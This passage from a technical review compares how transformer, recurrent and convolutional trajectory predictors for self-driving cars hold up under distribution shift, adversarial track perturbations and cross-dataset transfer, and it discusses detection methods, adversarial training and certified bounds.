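AutoBot's penalty is always the value that equal probabilities would give, which strongly suggests that its probabilities carried no information in this set-up. That is why they look perfectly stable under shift. The other three transformers still did better than equal probabilities on every held-out set. But on the scenes with deleted agents, MTR lost about three-fifths of its advantage over equal probabilities, Scene Transformer half and Wayformer a third. On unusual road layouts, each lost under a fifth. A lower probability for the best path may reflect a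 more ambiguous scene rather than a mistake, and the penalty doesn't show whether that path still ranked first. Nobody has published the same figures for a recurrent or convolutional model on these splits.

### What the Shifts challenge compared

Yandex and its partners ran a competition on the dataset in 2021 and ranked entries by R-AUC. These are the results on the full test set, with unfamiliar and Moscow scenes together:

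| Entry | R-AUC | cNLL | R-AUC divided by cNLL | minADE (m) | Probability-weighted error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (convolution and GRU) | 10.572 | 65.147 | 0.16 | 0.824 | 1.082 |
| First place, SBteam | 2.571 | 15.676 | 0.16 | 0.526 | 1.850 |
| Second place, Pustynnikov and Eremeev (transformer) | 2.619 | 15.599 | 0.17 | 0.495 | 1.326 |
| Third place, Tseng and colleagues (convolution, attention and GRU) | 8.637 | 61.864 | 0.14 | 0.799 | 1.017 |

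The transformer's R-AUC is 75% lower than the baseline's, but nearly all of that gain came from smaller errors. Its uncertainty was no better at finding the bad predictions, because R-AUC divided by cNLL, the error with every prediction kept, is almost the same for both models. This ratio would be 0.5 if the uncertainty ranked scenes at random. Pustynnikov and Eremeev also trained their paths on cNLL itself, with several modes, and the baseline still had the lower probability-weighted error. They report no separate scores for Moscow and the unfamiliar cities, so the transformer's relative degradation is unknown.

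cNLL is itself a questionable yardstick. *Shifts* fixes every spread at 1 m, and *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (2023) objects that a probabilistic forecast should be free to state any spread. A 3 m error five seconds ahead costs the same whether the model was sure of the position or had warned that it was vague.

Pustynnikov and Eremeev also tested replacing a small feed-forward output network with a transformer decoder, while keeping the encoder design, a VectorNet that already uses attention. R-AUC fell from 2.942 to 2.619, cNLL from 17.04 to 15.60 and minADE from 0.514 m to 0.495 m, while the probability-weighted error stayed at 1.33 m. The transformer decoder was slightly better overall, but without separate scores for new cities, we can't tell whether it also held up better there.

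Tseng and colleagues did the reverse, adding a self-attention layer to a convolutional encoder and keeping the GRU decoder. They do report the two kinds of data separately, for the development set, whose unfamiliar scenes come from Skolkovo, Innopolis and Modiin. The errors are average displacement errors:

| Encoder | Moscow, without attention | Unfamiliar, without attention | Moscow, with attention | Unfamiliar, with attention |
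|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet18 | 1.225 | 1.300 (+6%) | 1.174 | 1.325 (+13%) |
| NFNet50 | 1.360 | 1.392 (+2%) | 1.155 | 1.265 (+10%) |
| NFNet18, distance errors added to the loss | 1.197 | 1.299 (+9%) | 1.139 | 1.227 (+8%) |

Attention lowered the error in Moscow in all three cases and on unfamiliar data in two. Relative degradation rose in two cases, mainly because the Moscow error fell more. Whether these results favor attention therefore depends on the measure, and the differences are small enough for chance variation between training runs to matter. The two Shifts baselines compare decoders on the same kind of image encoder, with separate scores for familiar and unfamiliar data. The flow's minADE rose by a slightly smaller percentage in the unfamiliar cities than the GRU's, but both decoders are recurrent. None of these studies compares a recurrent decoder with a transformer decoder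 in this way, so they can't show how much of a difference in robustness between the families comes from the decoder.

### Recognising an unfamiliar scene

If accuracy falls in unfamiliar scenes, the car should at least detect them. Detectors are usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar scene gets a higher warning score than a random familiar one, so 50% is equivalent to guessing. With uncertainty as the warning score, the Shifts baselines reached between 50.9% and 52.8% on the test set. Malinin and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about the driver's choice is high everywhere and hides the effect of an unfamiliar place. They also consider detecting unfamiliar scenes less important than detecting errors, since a model can be accurate in a new city and wrong on a rare manoeuvre in a familiar one.

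De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, use the fact that a car always knows how the last few seconds turned out. They freeze the predictor's encoder and train an extra decoder to predict the second half of the observed history from the first half. On the road, the software can then compute that decoder's error $\mathcal{L}_{\text{past}}$ immediately. The warning score is the size of the error's gradient with respect to $h_L$, the input of the decoder's last layer:

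$$S = \lVert \nabla_{h_L} \mathcal{L}_{\text{past}} \rVert_2$$

Roughly, $S$ measures how much the hidden features would have to change to fit what the agent actually did. Computing it takes 3 to 4 milliseconds and leaves the original forecasts unchanged.

On Shifts, this score reached an AUROC of 71.0%, compared with 56.8% for the best earlier method, which models the encoder's features as a mixture of Gaussians. The error $\mathcal{L}_{\text{past}}$ alone reached only 51%. For a Gaussian output, the gradient grows with the error divided by the square of the predicted spread, so the score may partly reflect the predicted spread, which could help explain why it does better than the error alone.

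An AUROC of 71% is also modest in practice. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar scenes followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of familiar scenes would correctly flag about 31% of unfamiliar ones.

De Vita and colleagues also trained HiVT, a transformer, on Argoverse 1 without certain manoeuvres and tried to detect those manoeuvres later. The best of three standard detectors is shown for comparison:

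| Manoeuvre missing from training | Gradient score | Best standard detector |
|---|---|---|
| Right turns | 71.3% | 61.0% |
| Left turns | 70.3% | 55.2% |
| High speeds | 79.2% | 70.8% |

These results are less secure than the ones on Shifts. On Argoverse, the unfamiliar scenes often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, contrary to the method's assumption, and the results varied more between runs. An AUROC above 50% is hard to reconcile with smaller gradients unless the sign of the score was reversed, and the correct sign can't be known in advance on the road. The researchers attribute the Argoverse results to unstable training after so much data was removed. In a driving simulator, the score predicted a planner's collisions at intersections one second ahead with an AUROC of 96.1%, compared with 67.9% for the best alternative, but predicting an imminent collision is a different task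 from recognising an unfamiliar city.

### Switching to a simpler predictor

A warning about a forecast is useful only if the car has a better option than following it. Navarro and colleagues mention *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble* (Li and colleagues, 2024) among methods for handling degraded forecasts while the system is running. *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble* pairs a learned predictor with a rule-based one and trains a router to choose between them for each scene.

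The earlier fault tests show why choosing between predictors is harder than detecting an unfamiliar input. Switching from MultiPath++ to the constant-velocity baseline would have cut the error by more than half when the heading was wrong by 90 degrees, but almost quadrupled it when the map was missing, though both inputs are unfamiliar. On the bent roads of Bahari and colleagues, the right fallback would have been the lane-following rule, since the constant-velocity prediction would have left the road. A router therefore has to estimate which predictor will be more accurate, and it has to learn this from training scenes that may not resemble the ones where the choice matters. Malinin and colleagues propose a response that needs no second predictor, in which the car drives more cautiously or asks a remote operator for help when uncertainty is high.

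## What deliberately altered tracks do to each family

The faults and unfamiliar scenes discussed so far arise by chance. Someone could also cause a bad forecast on purpose by driving a path altered just enough to mislead the network. In an example from *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, the automated vehicle brakes because it wrongly predicts a lane change, and on a motorway the driver behind may not stop in time.

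Researchers look for such paths by computer, in recorded scenes. They alter one vehicle's history $X$ by an amount $\delta$ and search for the alteration that pushes the forecast furthest from the recorded future $y$:

$$\max_{\delta \in C}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert M_\theta(X+\delta)_t - y_t\big\rVert_2$$

The set $C$ contains the alterations the attacker may make. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the network's parameters to search for the small change that raises the error most, so the results come closer to the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit tracks and observe the forecasts, so the results come closer to what an outsider could achieve.

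### Limits on the attacker

If $C$ is too loose, any predictor looks fragile. *On Adversarial Robustness* therefore limits the change in each position to 1 m, which keeps a 1.7 m wide car inside a 3.7 m wide lane if it started in the middle. Speed, acceleration and the change in acceleration must also stay within three standard deviations of their averages in the dataset.

The second limit was too loose. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) point out in *AdvDO* that the highest acceleration in nuScenes is above 20 m/s², while a top sports car reaches about 10 m/s². Accelerations computed from sparse positions are unreliable, and the effect of a 1 m limit depends on the sampling rate. Moving one position by $\delta$ changes the acceleration computed at that moment by $2\delta/\Delta t^2$, where $\Delta t$ is the time between samples. At nuScenes' two samples per second, a shift of 1 m adds 8 m/s²,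 roughly the deceleration of an emergency stop. At ten samples per second, it adds 200 m/s², which no car can reach.

Hagenus and colleagues warn that altering a track can also make the recorded future the wrong answer. Suppose a car turned left in the recording, but the altered track brings it to the junction too fast to turn. The test would then count a correct forecast of going straight on as a large error.

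Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) measured how much these limits matter. They attacked the recurrent Trajectron++ on 1,024 left turns from a driving simulator, with 1.2 seconds of history and a 1.2-second horizon. In every attack, the altered positions had to stay within 0.9 m of the recorded ones. The figures are averages over 100 sampled forecasts per scene, not the best of them:

| What the attack may change | Average error (m) | Average acceleration in the altered track (m/s²) |
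|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 | 0.5 |
| Positions | 4.045 | 53.4 |
| Positions, with limits from the dataset's statistics | 3.073 | 49.4 |
| Accelerations and curvature, within limits for a real car | 1.030 | 1.7 |
| Accelerations and curvature, with the future path also kept near the recorded one | 0.250 | 0.9 |

Under attack, the same network's error is 35 times as high in the second row and about twice as high in the last. The altered tracks in the second row need an average acceleration of more than five times gravity, so most of that error comes from inputs that no vehicle could produce.

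The last row probably understates how much altered tracks can increase the error. Under the same limits, an attack aimed at the final error produced an average error of 0.581 m, more than twice that of the attack aimed directly at the average error. The search in the direct attack therefore stopped well short of the worst case, and the network's worst average error is at least five times its average error on unaltered tracks.

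### AgentFormer and Trajectron++ under the same attack

The closest thing to a fair test of the families is Cao and colleagues' comparison of AgentFormer, a transformer, with Trajectron++ on the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes. Both models received two seconds of history and predicted six seconds. The white-box attack altered a car's accelerations and curvature, then converted them into positions with a bicycle model so that a car could drive every altered track. It penalised tracks that strayed more than about 1 m. Five licensed drivers reviewed 50 altered tracks and judged that about two tracks broke traffic rules.

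In the main version, the attack fixed the car's state at the start of the history and could change everything after it:

| Model | Average error (m) | Final error (m) | Miss rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer, with map | 1.83 → 3.39 (+85%) | 3.81 → 5.75 (+51%) | 28.2% → 44.0% | 4.7% → 10.4% |
| Trajectron++, with map | 1.88 → 3.20 (+70%) | 4.10 → 8.56 (+109%) | 35.1% → 57.2% | 7.9% → 15.9% |
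| AgentFormer, no map | 2.20 → 3.81 (+73%) | 4.82 → 6.01 (+25%) | 35.0% → 49.8% | 7.3% → 13.3% |
| Trajectron++, no map | 2.10 → 3.58 (+70%) | 5.00 → 9.36 (+87%) | 41.1% → 76.8% | 9.6% → 17.8% |

With maps, average error rises more for the transformer, AgentFormer, while final error rises much more for the recurrent model, Trajectron++. Both results hold in metres and in percentages. Trajectron++'s miss rate also rises more, by 22 percentage points against 16. Its off-road rate rises by more percentage points than AgentFormer's (8.0 against 5.7), but AgentFormer's has the larger percentage increase (121% against 101%).

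The average and final errors probably disagree because the models go wrong at different times. Over twelve steps, the final error is 1.85 times the average if error grows in proportion to time, and 2.66 times the average if it grows with the square of time. Under attack, this ratio rises from 2.18 to 2.68 for Trajectron++ and falls from 2.08 to 1.70 for AgentFormer. Trajectron++ outputs accelerations and turning rates for its vehicle model, and a steady mistake in either produces an error that grows with the square of time. AgentFormer outputs positions, which can be wrong from the first step. This explanation fits the numbers, but nobody has tested it. When a model predicts several paths, the best average and final errors may also come from different paths.

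### Whether attention explains the difference

Cao and colleagues found that the attack changed the forecast for the attacking car more in AgentFormer than in Trajectron++. They suggest that AgentFormer is more vulnerable because its attention connects any agent's past directly to any agent's future.

Their own results give this idea little support. They also ran a version of the attack that fixes the car's present state and alters only how it got there:

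| Model | Average error (m) | Final error (m) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer, with map | 2.23 (+22%) | 4.54 (+19%) | 34.5% |
| Trajectron++, with map | 2.48 (+32%) | 5.57 (+36%) | 47.5% |
| AgentFormer, no map | 2.54 (+15%) | 5.54 (+15%) | 39.3% |
| Trajectron++, no map | 2.49 (+19%) | 7.54 (+51%) | 49.5% |

Here Trajectron++ loses more accuracy than AgentFormer on every measure, with and without a map. This version is also the cleaner test, because the car's current position and speed match the recording, so the recorded future is still a sensible answer. In the main version, the attack can leave the car going 1 m/s faster at the moment of the forecast, and a reasonable forecast would then end 6 m further on. Some of the extra error in the main version is therefore not a forecasting mistake. Cao and colleagues conclude from the gap between the two versions that predictors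 rely heavily on the present state, which may also be true.

If direct attention were the weakness, the damage should also spread more easily from the attacking car to its neighbours in AgentFormer. When only the attacker's track changed, the other agents' average error was 2.03 m in AgentFormer and 1.98 m in Trajectron++, and their final error was 4.21 m and 4.68 m. Compared with the ordinary scores of the versions with maps, average error rose by 11% in AgentFormer and 5% in Trajectron++, while final error rose by 10% and 14%, so the ranking again reverses between the two measures. A proper test would remove the attention links between past and future and repeat the attack, which the study doesn't do.

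Cao and colleagues also repeated the main attack with the scores closest to measuring safety, which weight each error by how much that forecast would affect the automated vehicle's own plan. With maps, the transformer AgentFormer and the recurrent model Trajectron++ were about equally vulnerable. The weighted average error rose by 49% for both, and the weighted final error rose by 38% for AgentFormer and 37% for Trajectron++. Without maps, AgentFormer did worse. Its weighted average error rose by 53% and its weighted final error by 57%, compared with 40% and 33% for Trajectron++.

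Cao and colleagues also reran the older attack from *On Adversarial Robustness*. With its original limits, it raised AgentFormer's average error by 28% and Trajectron++'s by 35%, but about a tenth of its tracks broke the limits on curvature. With corrected limits, it raised both by only 3%. Their own attack, which also respected the limits of a real vehicle, raised them by 85% and 70%, so the 3% came from a weak search and doesn't show that the models are robust.

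### Transfer between models

An outside attacker would not usually have access to a vehicle's predictor, so Cao and colleagues optimised tracks against one model and tested them on a second. Their transfer rate is the damage to the second model divided by the damage to the first. The rate was at least 77% between two versions of the same design, one with a map and one without. Tracks also transferred between AgentFormer and Trajectron++.

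If a track optimised against a recurrent network also misleads a transformer, replacing one with the other is not enough to defend against the attack, and an attacker would not need to know which family a vehicle uses. This would also suggest that part of the weakness comes from what both networks learn from the same data, such as treating a slight drift as the start of a lane change, rather than from how they process it.

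### Attacks on recurrent and convolutional models

Other studies of altered tracks include no transformer. *On Adversarial Robustness* attacked FQA, which uses an LSTM, GRIP++, which combines convolution with a GRU, and Trajectron++. It tested them on 100 scenes each from nuScenes, Apolloscape (urban traffic) and NGSIM (motorways). The attack raised the error by about 150% on average, and in 62.2% of cases it moved the forecast by more than half a lane width. The attack used the loose limits that Cao and colleagues criticised, so these figures are best read as an upper range.

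Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DTP-Attack*, tested GRIP++ and Trajectron++ with a black-box method that uses only whether an altered track has reached a set goal. The attack starts from a track that reaches the goal and moves it as close as possible to the original. One goal is a forecast wrong by a set number of metres. Another is a forecast shifted 2 m sideways or 3 m lengthwise, so that the car seems about to turn, accelerate or brake, and a success on this goal must also respect the limits of a real vehicle. The researchers scored Trajectron++ on its most probable path.

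| Model | Data | Average error (m) | Size of the change to the track (m) | Success in faking a manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++ | nuScenes | 4.34 → 8.27 | 0.21 | 81% |
| Trajectron++ | nuScenes | 3.84 → 8.15 | 0.12 | 78% |
| Trajectron++, with map | nuScenes | 1.99 → 4.05 | 0.45 | 41% |
| GRIP++ | Apolloscape | 1.66 → 4.68 | 0.29 | 76% |
| Trajectron++ | Apolloscape | 1.00 → 4.23 | 0.36 | 80% |

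The size of the change an attack needs to make to a track is more informative than the percentage rise in error, and it gives no clear ranking of Trajectron++ and GRIP++. The attack needed a smaller change for Trajectron++ than for GRIP++ on nuScenes, and a larger one on Apolloscape. The percentage rise mostly reflects how small the ordinary error was, because the attack stops soon after the average error passes a target (3.5 m on Apolloscape and 7.5 m on nuScenes), and the models without a map all end up a little above it. On Apolloscape, Trajectron++'s error more than quadruples and GRIP++'s nearly triples, but that difference doesn't show that Trajectron++ is weaker.

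The map made the clearest difference. With it, the attack on Trajectron++ needed a change nearly four times as large, still fell well short of the 7.5 m target, and faked a manoeuvre about half as often. The map helped less in AdvDO, where the attack raised Trajectron++'s error by 70% both with the map (to 3.20 m) and without it (to 3.58 m). The two results don't contradict each other, because the attacks differ in strength and in how they score several paths, but it remains unclear how much a map protects against attacks.

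### Altering the track through the sensors

A driver would find it hard to follow a computed path exactly. Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, add that most such paths assume a particular speed for the automated vehicle. Their attack uses a parked car. Objects placed around it, such as sheets of cardboard, disturb the automated vehicle's laser scanner, so the perception software reports the parked car in slightly wrong positions. The predictor then forecasts that the parked car will pull out.

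Lou and colleagues used both Trajectron++ and AgentFormer. On nuScenes, the attack caused collisions in up to 63% of cases, along with sudden braking, acceleration and lane changes. It also worked on a real test car. The 63% is the highest rate they found and doesn't compare the two predictors. The study shows that a false track reaching the predictor through the perception software can be as harmful as one that someone actually drives, and that it doesn't require an expert driver.

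Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, did the same to camera-based perception, with a printed pattern on a vehicle's bodywork. As the automated vehicle passes, it views the pattern from changing angles, and the detected position of the painted car drifts towards the vehicle's lane. The drift averaged 0.52 m by the third frame. The researchers fed it through two complete driving systems:

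| | Trajectron++ system | HiVT system |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | recurrent | transformer |
| Change in the forecast (m) | 2.84 | 3.02 |
| Smallest distance between the forecast and the vehicle's planned path (m) | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| Strongest braking (m/s²) | 3.43 | 4.45 |
| Scenes with hard braking | 55.3% | 62.2% |

The system with the transformer did slightly worse on all four measures, and its forecast changed more in five of the six combinations of detector and vehicle type. But the systems also use different trackers and planners. A tracker that smooths positions less would pass more of the drift to the predictor, and a more cautious planner would brake harder for the same forecast. The 6% difference in the forecasts is small enough that the tracker alone could explain it.

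### From a wrong forecast to a wrong manoeuvre

Cao and colleagues fed the attacked forecasts to two planners, again on 150 scenes. One planner follows the middle of its lane, and the other can choose among many paths. They ran each planner once following a single six-second plan to the end and once making a new plan every half second. With replanning, the attack had to mislead six forecasts in a row.

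| Outcome, out of 150 scenes | One plan for six seconds | New plan every half second |
|---|---|---|
| Lane-following planner, collisions | 26 | 12 |
| Flexible planner, collisions | 10 | 7 |
| Flexible planner, left the road | 43 | 23 |

Replanning cut the lane-following planner's collisions by more than half, because a wrong forecast lasts only until the next one. That planner never left the road, but it couldn't swerve around oncoming cars, so it had 2.6 times as many collisions as the flexible planner with a single plan and 1.7 times as many with replanning. The other cars replayed their recorded paths and could not react, so some of the collisions may be ones that a real driver would have avoided. Cao and colleagues list no counts for the same scenes without the attack, and they don't compare the two predictors here.

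Schumann and colleagues also tried the reverse, which they consider more dangerous. The altered car heads for a collision while the forecast still looks safe. More than 70% of the altered tracks ended in a collision that the forecast did not show, and the vehicle had at most 1.2 seconds left to react. The forecasts' average error against the original recording was 0.123 m or 0.105 m depending on the limits, practically the same as the 0.115 m without an attack, so distance errors alone would not have revealed the problem.

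It is less clear that the attack exposes a flaw in Trajectron++. It moved the observed positions by at most about 7 cm on average and made most of its changes after the moment of the forecast. Any driver can decide to swerve a second later, and no network, recurrent or transformer, can predict that from past motion. A predictor can still include the dangerous manoeuvre as a low-probability path, and the planner can leave room for it.

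### Adversarial training

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked examples. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, describe it as two nested problems. In the notation used here:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in C} L\big(M_\theta(X+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner search finds the worst alteration for the current network, and the outer step adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss $L$ on it. This makes training slow because it requires an attack for every batch of examples. *On Adversarial Robustness* avoided it for that reason and because a network trained against one attack goal may not resist others. The paper instead used two methods that need less computation: random feasible changes to the training tracks, and smoothing, which works because attacked tracks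 tend to switch between braking and accelerating more often than normal ones. Together they reduced the error under attack by 28%.

Cao and colleagues applied adversarial training to AgentFormer with a map, once with the older attack and once with their own. All three networks then faced the main AdvDO attack:

| AgentFormer trained on | Miss rate, ordinary | Miss rate, attacked | Off-road rate, ordinary | Off-road rate, attacked | Average error, attacked (m) | Final error, attacked (m) |
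|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tracks | 28.2% | 44.0% | 4.7% | 10.4% | 3.39 | 5.75 |
| Tracks from the older attack | 37.8% | 42.2% | 10.2% | 13.8% | 2.81 | 5.92 |
| Tracks from AdvDO | 35.1% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 8.9% | 2.54 | 5.21 |

Training on AdvDO tracks removed 0.85 m of the 1.56 m that the attack had added to the average error, or 54%, which matches the robustness improvement reported in the paper. Training on the older attack's partly infeasible tracks reduced accuracy on ordinary tracks more and raised the final error under attack.

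The better defence also makes forecasts on ordinary tracks much worse. The hardened network misses in 35.1% of ordinary cases instead of 28.2%, and its forecasts leave the road almost twice as often. Its miss rate rises only to 36.4% under attack, so it looks almost immune when judged by relative degradation. But nearly half of the reduction in the gap between ordinary and attacked miss rates comes from doing worse on ordinary tracks. If all misses count equally, the hardened network would miss less often overall only if attacks made up more than about 48% of the tracks it met. A miss under attack may well be more dangerous than an ordinary one, but deliberate attacks on the road would still have to be far more common than expected for the hardening to be worthwhile.

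A later method seems to avoid most of the loss of accuracy on ordinary data. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) combined adversarial training with extra training tracks made specifically for driving. Compared with a model trained on ordinary data, performance improved by 46% on attacked data and fell by only 3% on ordinary data. The extra tracks are probably important, since in AdvDO, adding realistic altered tracks that were not designed to fool the network to AgentFormer's training data lowered its average error on ordinary data from 1.83 m to 1.69 m. No study has put recurrent or convolutional predictors through the same adversarial training as a transformer, so these results don't show whether they would lose more or less accuracy for the same protection.

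### Certified bounds

Training a predictor against known attacks does not guarantee that it will withstand a stronger one. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues therefore try to prove a limit on how far any small change to the input track can move a forecast (*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, 2024). They use randomised smoothing, which works with any network because it only requires running the network many times.

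The method adds random noise to every coordinate of the track, drawn from a bell curve with spread $\sigma$, and runs the predictor on many noisy copies. The smoothed forecast $\tilde f(X)$ is the median of the results, computed separately for each output coordinate. Let $q_p(X)$ be the value below which a share $p$ of the noisy forecasts fall, and $\Phi(z)$ the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. For every change $r$ whose total size is at most $R$,

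$$q_{\Phi(-R/\sigma)}(X)\ \le\ \tilde f(X+r)\ \le\ q_{\Phi(R/\sigma)}(X)$$

If $R$ equals $\sigma$, the bounds are the 16th and 84th percentiles of the noisy forecasts. If a pedestrian's forecast final position is 3.0 m ahead at the lower percentile and 3.8 m ahead at the upper one, no change of size $R$ can move the smoothed forecast out of that interval. For a change twice as large, the bounds widen to about the 2nd and 98th percentiles.

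The noise level trades accuracy against tight bounds. Very little noise leaves the forecast almost unchanged but gives wide bounds. With a great deal of noise, the bounds are tight because the network returns nearly the same useless forecast for every input. Bahari and colleagues recover some accuracy by passing each noisy track through a denoising filter before the predictor.

The bounds also cover only small changes, because $R$ limits the combined change to the whole track. Moving each of nine observed positions by 10 cm already uses up $R = 0.3$ m. The attacks on nuScenes may move each of four positions by up to 1 m, which needs $R = 2$ m. Even with bounds as wide as the 2nd to 98th percentile, the noise would then need a spread of 1 m on every coordinate, which is large compared with the 2.5 m that a car in slow traffic at 5 m/s moves between positions. These certificates suit small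 sensor errors better than deliberate driving. They are also computed from a finite number of noisy samples, so in practice the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty.

Bahari and colleagues tested smoothing on pedestrian recordings with D-Pool, which pools information about neighbours much as Social LSTM does, the attention-based AutoBot, and EqMotion, whose forecasts rotate with the scene. Because smoothing treats each predictor as a black box, the width of the bounds at a fixed $\sigma$ and $R$ would be a fairer way to compare families than any attack, since it doesn't depend on how well a search worked. No such comparison of recurrent, convolutional and transformer predictors exists for driving data.

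Certification is harder when a predictor outputs several paths. Bahari and colleagues certify the path closest to the recorded future, but on the road nobody knows yet which path that is. *TrajRS* (2026) also treats a stricter case, in which all predicted paths must lie within a safe distance of the true future. The test again uses noisy copies of the track and passes if the condition holds for at least half of them. By Yan and Yin's general formula, if the condition holds for 90% of the copies, the test would still pass after any change to the track smaller than about $1.28\,\sigma$. Checking either condition requires the true future, so both can be used to grade a predictor on recorded data but not to decide, in a moving vehicle, whether to trust a new forecast.

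## Transfer to other datasets, and the effect of data and model size

A predictor can receive unfamiliar input even when no one has altered the tracks. A car may start operating in a city with different junctions and driving habits, or a new map supplier may describe ordinary streets with different numbers. Researchers imitate these changes by training on one dataset and testing on another, or by keeping one kind of scene out of the training data.

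### Making datasets comparable

A network trained on Argoverse 2 can't run on Waymo data without adaptation. Waymo provides a shorter history, scores more agents, and sometimes requires a forecast of the recording car itself. It doesn't label the lanes inside junctions or give their boundaries, as Argoverse 2 does. Argoverse 2 stores only the two ends of a straight lane, while Waymo stores a dense row of points.

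*Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations* (Yao, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reduces Argoverse 2 and Waymo to what they share. Each scene keeps five seconds of history, the lane centrelines and crossings, and one target agent, other than the recording car, that is visible throughout. Waymo recordings in this format last 9.1 seconds, which leaves 4.1 seconds to predict, so all scores cover that horizon. This gives 24,988 test scenes from Argoverse 2 and 42,465 from Waymo.

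Removing part of the map had little effect on accuracy by itself. Yao retrained two existing models on the trimmed Argoverse 2 data. Forecast-MAE's accuracy stayed the same, because that model had never used the missing features, and QCNet's changed only marginally.

*UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) uses a different common format for nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo, with two seconds of history, a six-second horizon, vehicles only and map points half a metre apart. The shorter history matters because the two studies disagree about which dataset is better to train on.

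### From Argoverse 2 to Waymo and back

Yao's group compared QCNet, Forecast-MAE and their own polynomial model. The polynomial model describes five seconds of an agent's past by the six control points of a smooth curve (12 numbers) instead of 50 positions, and each lane piece by four control points. Its main inductive bias is that this input prevents it from fitting the small irregularities of one dataset's tracks or the spacing of that dataset's map points.

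The polynomial model has two versions. The target-focused version is trained like Forecast-MAE, to predict six paths for the target agent but only one for every other agent. The all-agent version is trained like QCNet, to predict six paths for every agent, with equal weight. The 2024 study trained the models on Argoverse 2, and in 2025 Yao and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction. The figures below are minADE over six paths, in metres, from the dissertation in which Yao repeated both experiments, and the percentages are relative degradation.

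| Model | Parameters (millions) | Trained and tested on Argoverse 2 | Trained on Argoverse 2, tested on Waymo | Trained and tested on Waymo | Trained on Waymo, tested on Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 7.6 | 0.400 | 0.516 (+29%) | 0.348 | 0.678 (+95%) |
| Forecast-MAE | 1.9 | 0.423 | 0.718 (+70%) | 0.374 | 0.699 (+87%) |
| Polynomial, target-focused | 0.345 | 0.476 | 0.608 (+28%) | 0.369 | 0.687 (+86%) |
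| Polynomial, all-agent | 0.334 | 0.491 | 0.530 (+8%) | 0.359 | 0.611 (+70%) |

A model's accuracy on the dataset it was trained on did not reliably predict its accuracy on other datasets. Forecast-MAE was only 6% behind QCNet on Argoverse 2, but 39% behind it on Waymo. The all-agent polynomial model was the least accurate on Argoverse 2 but nearly the most accurate on Waymo.

When trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on Waymo, the all-agent polynomial model was more accurate than QCNet if each model made a single prediction, with an average error of 1.14 m against 1.32 m. With six predicted paths, QCNet was slightly more accurate, with an endpoint error of 1.02 m against 1.15 m. Yao's conclusion that the polynomial model had the strongest results in this transfer therefore holds for one prediction but not for six. When trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2, the polynomial model had the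 lowest error, by 10% on minADE and 1% on minFDE.

The 2025 paper reported a larger rise, 102.0%, for the Waymo-trained QCNet. Limited memory meant that this version received only the nearest 80 map elements, and Yao and colleagues suspected that the smaller map had hurt its robustness. With 150 elements the rise was still 94.8%, and accuracy on Waymo itself did not improve (0.348 m, compared with 0.344 m with 80 elements), so the map limit explains little of the loss.

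All three designs use attention. The polynomial model's encoder consists of standard transformer blocks that apply attention among lanes, between agents and lanes, and among agents, but not over time. A Kalman filter, a standard tracking method that corrects a running estimate with each new measurement, produces the control points. The filter is closer to a recurrent network's memory than to attention, though its update rule is fixed rather than learned. The experiment therefore compares transformers that differ in input format, size and training, and can't show how a recurrent or convolutional predictor would transfer.

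Yao and colleagues found that training on every agent in a scene equally, rather than on the target agents alone, lowered the error on Waymo from 0.661 m to 0.516 m for QCNet and from 0.626 m to 0.530 m for the polynomial model. Predicting one path for each non-target agent, as Forecast-MAE does, gave only a 2% improvement. Adding mirror images of the training scenes made the polynomial model slightly better on Argoverse 2 and slightly worse on Waymo.

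### A harder test or a worse transfer

The percentages in the table also reflect how hard each dataset is to predict. Comparing each model with a copy of the same design trained on the test dataset removes most of that effect. The next table makes that comparison from the same figures:

| Model | Extra error on Waymo after training on Argoverse 2 instead | Extra error on Argoverse 2 after training on Waymo instead |
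|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 48% | 70% |
| Forecast-MAE | 92% | 65% |
| Polynomial, target-focused | 65% | 44% |
| Polynomial, all-agent | 48% | 24% |

The all-agent polynomial model and QCNet now both do 48% worse on Waymo. The polynomial model's rise of only 8% in the first table came largely from moving to easier scenes. Its 24% rise on Argoverse 2 should also be treated with caution, because the version trained on that dataset was weak. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the Argoverse 2 models were trained to predict six seconds ahead and the Waymo models 4.1 seconds.

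In their 2025 study, Yao and colleagues expected Waymo's larger training set (472,235 scenes, against 199,908 in the other dataset) to give better transfer, but every model generalised poorly from it. When each model is compared with a copy trained on the test dataset, however, three of the four designs transferred better from Waymo than to it, and only QCNet transferred worse.

Two explanations appear in the 2025 paper, and the difficulty of the scenes is one of them. Waymo favours agents that are about to turn or change speed, but lengthening the history from 1.1 to 5 seconds moves the moment of prediction 3.9 seconds later, so a turn that used to lie in the future may already be over. To check this, they compared each agent's actual displacement with the displacement at constant velocity:

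$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{(\mathbf{p}_{\text{end}} - \mathbf{p}_{\text{start}})\,\mathbf{R}}{|\mathbf{v}_{\text{start}}| \times 4.1\ \text{s}}$$

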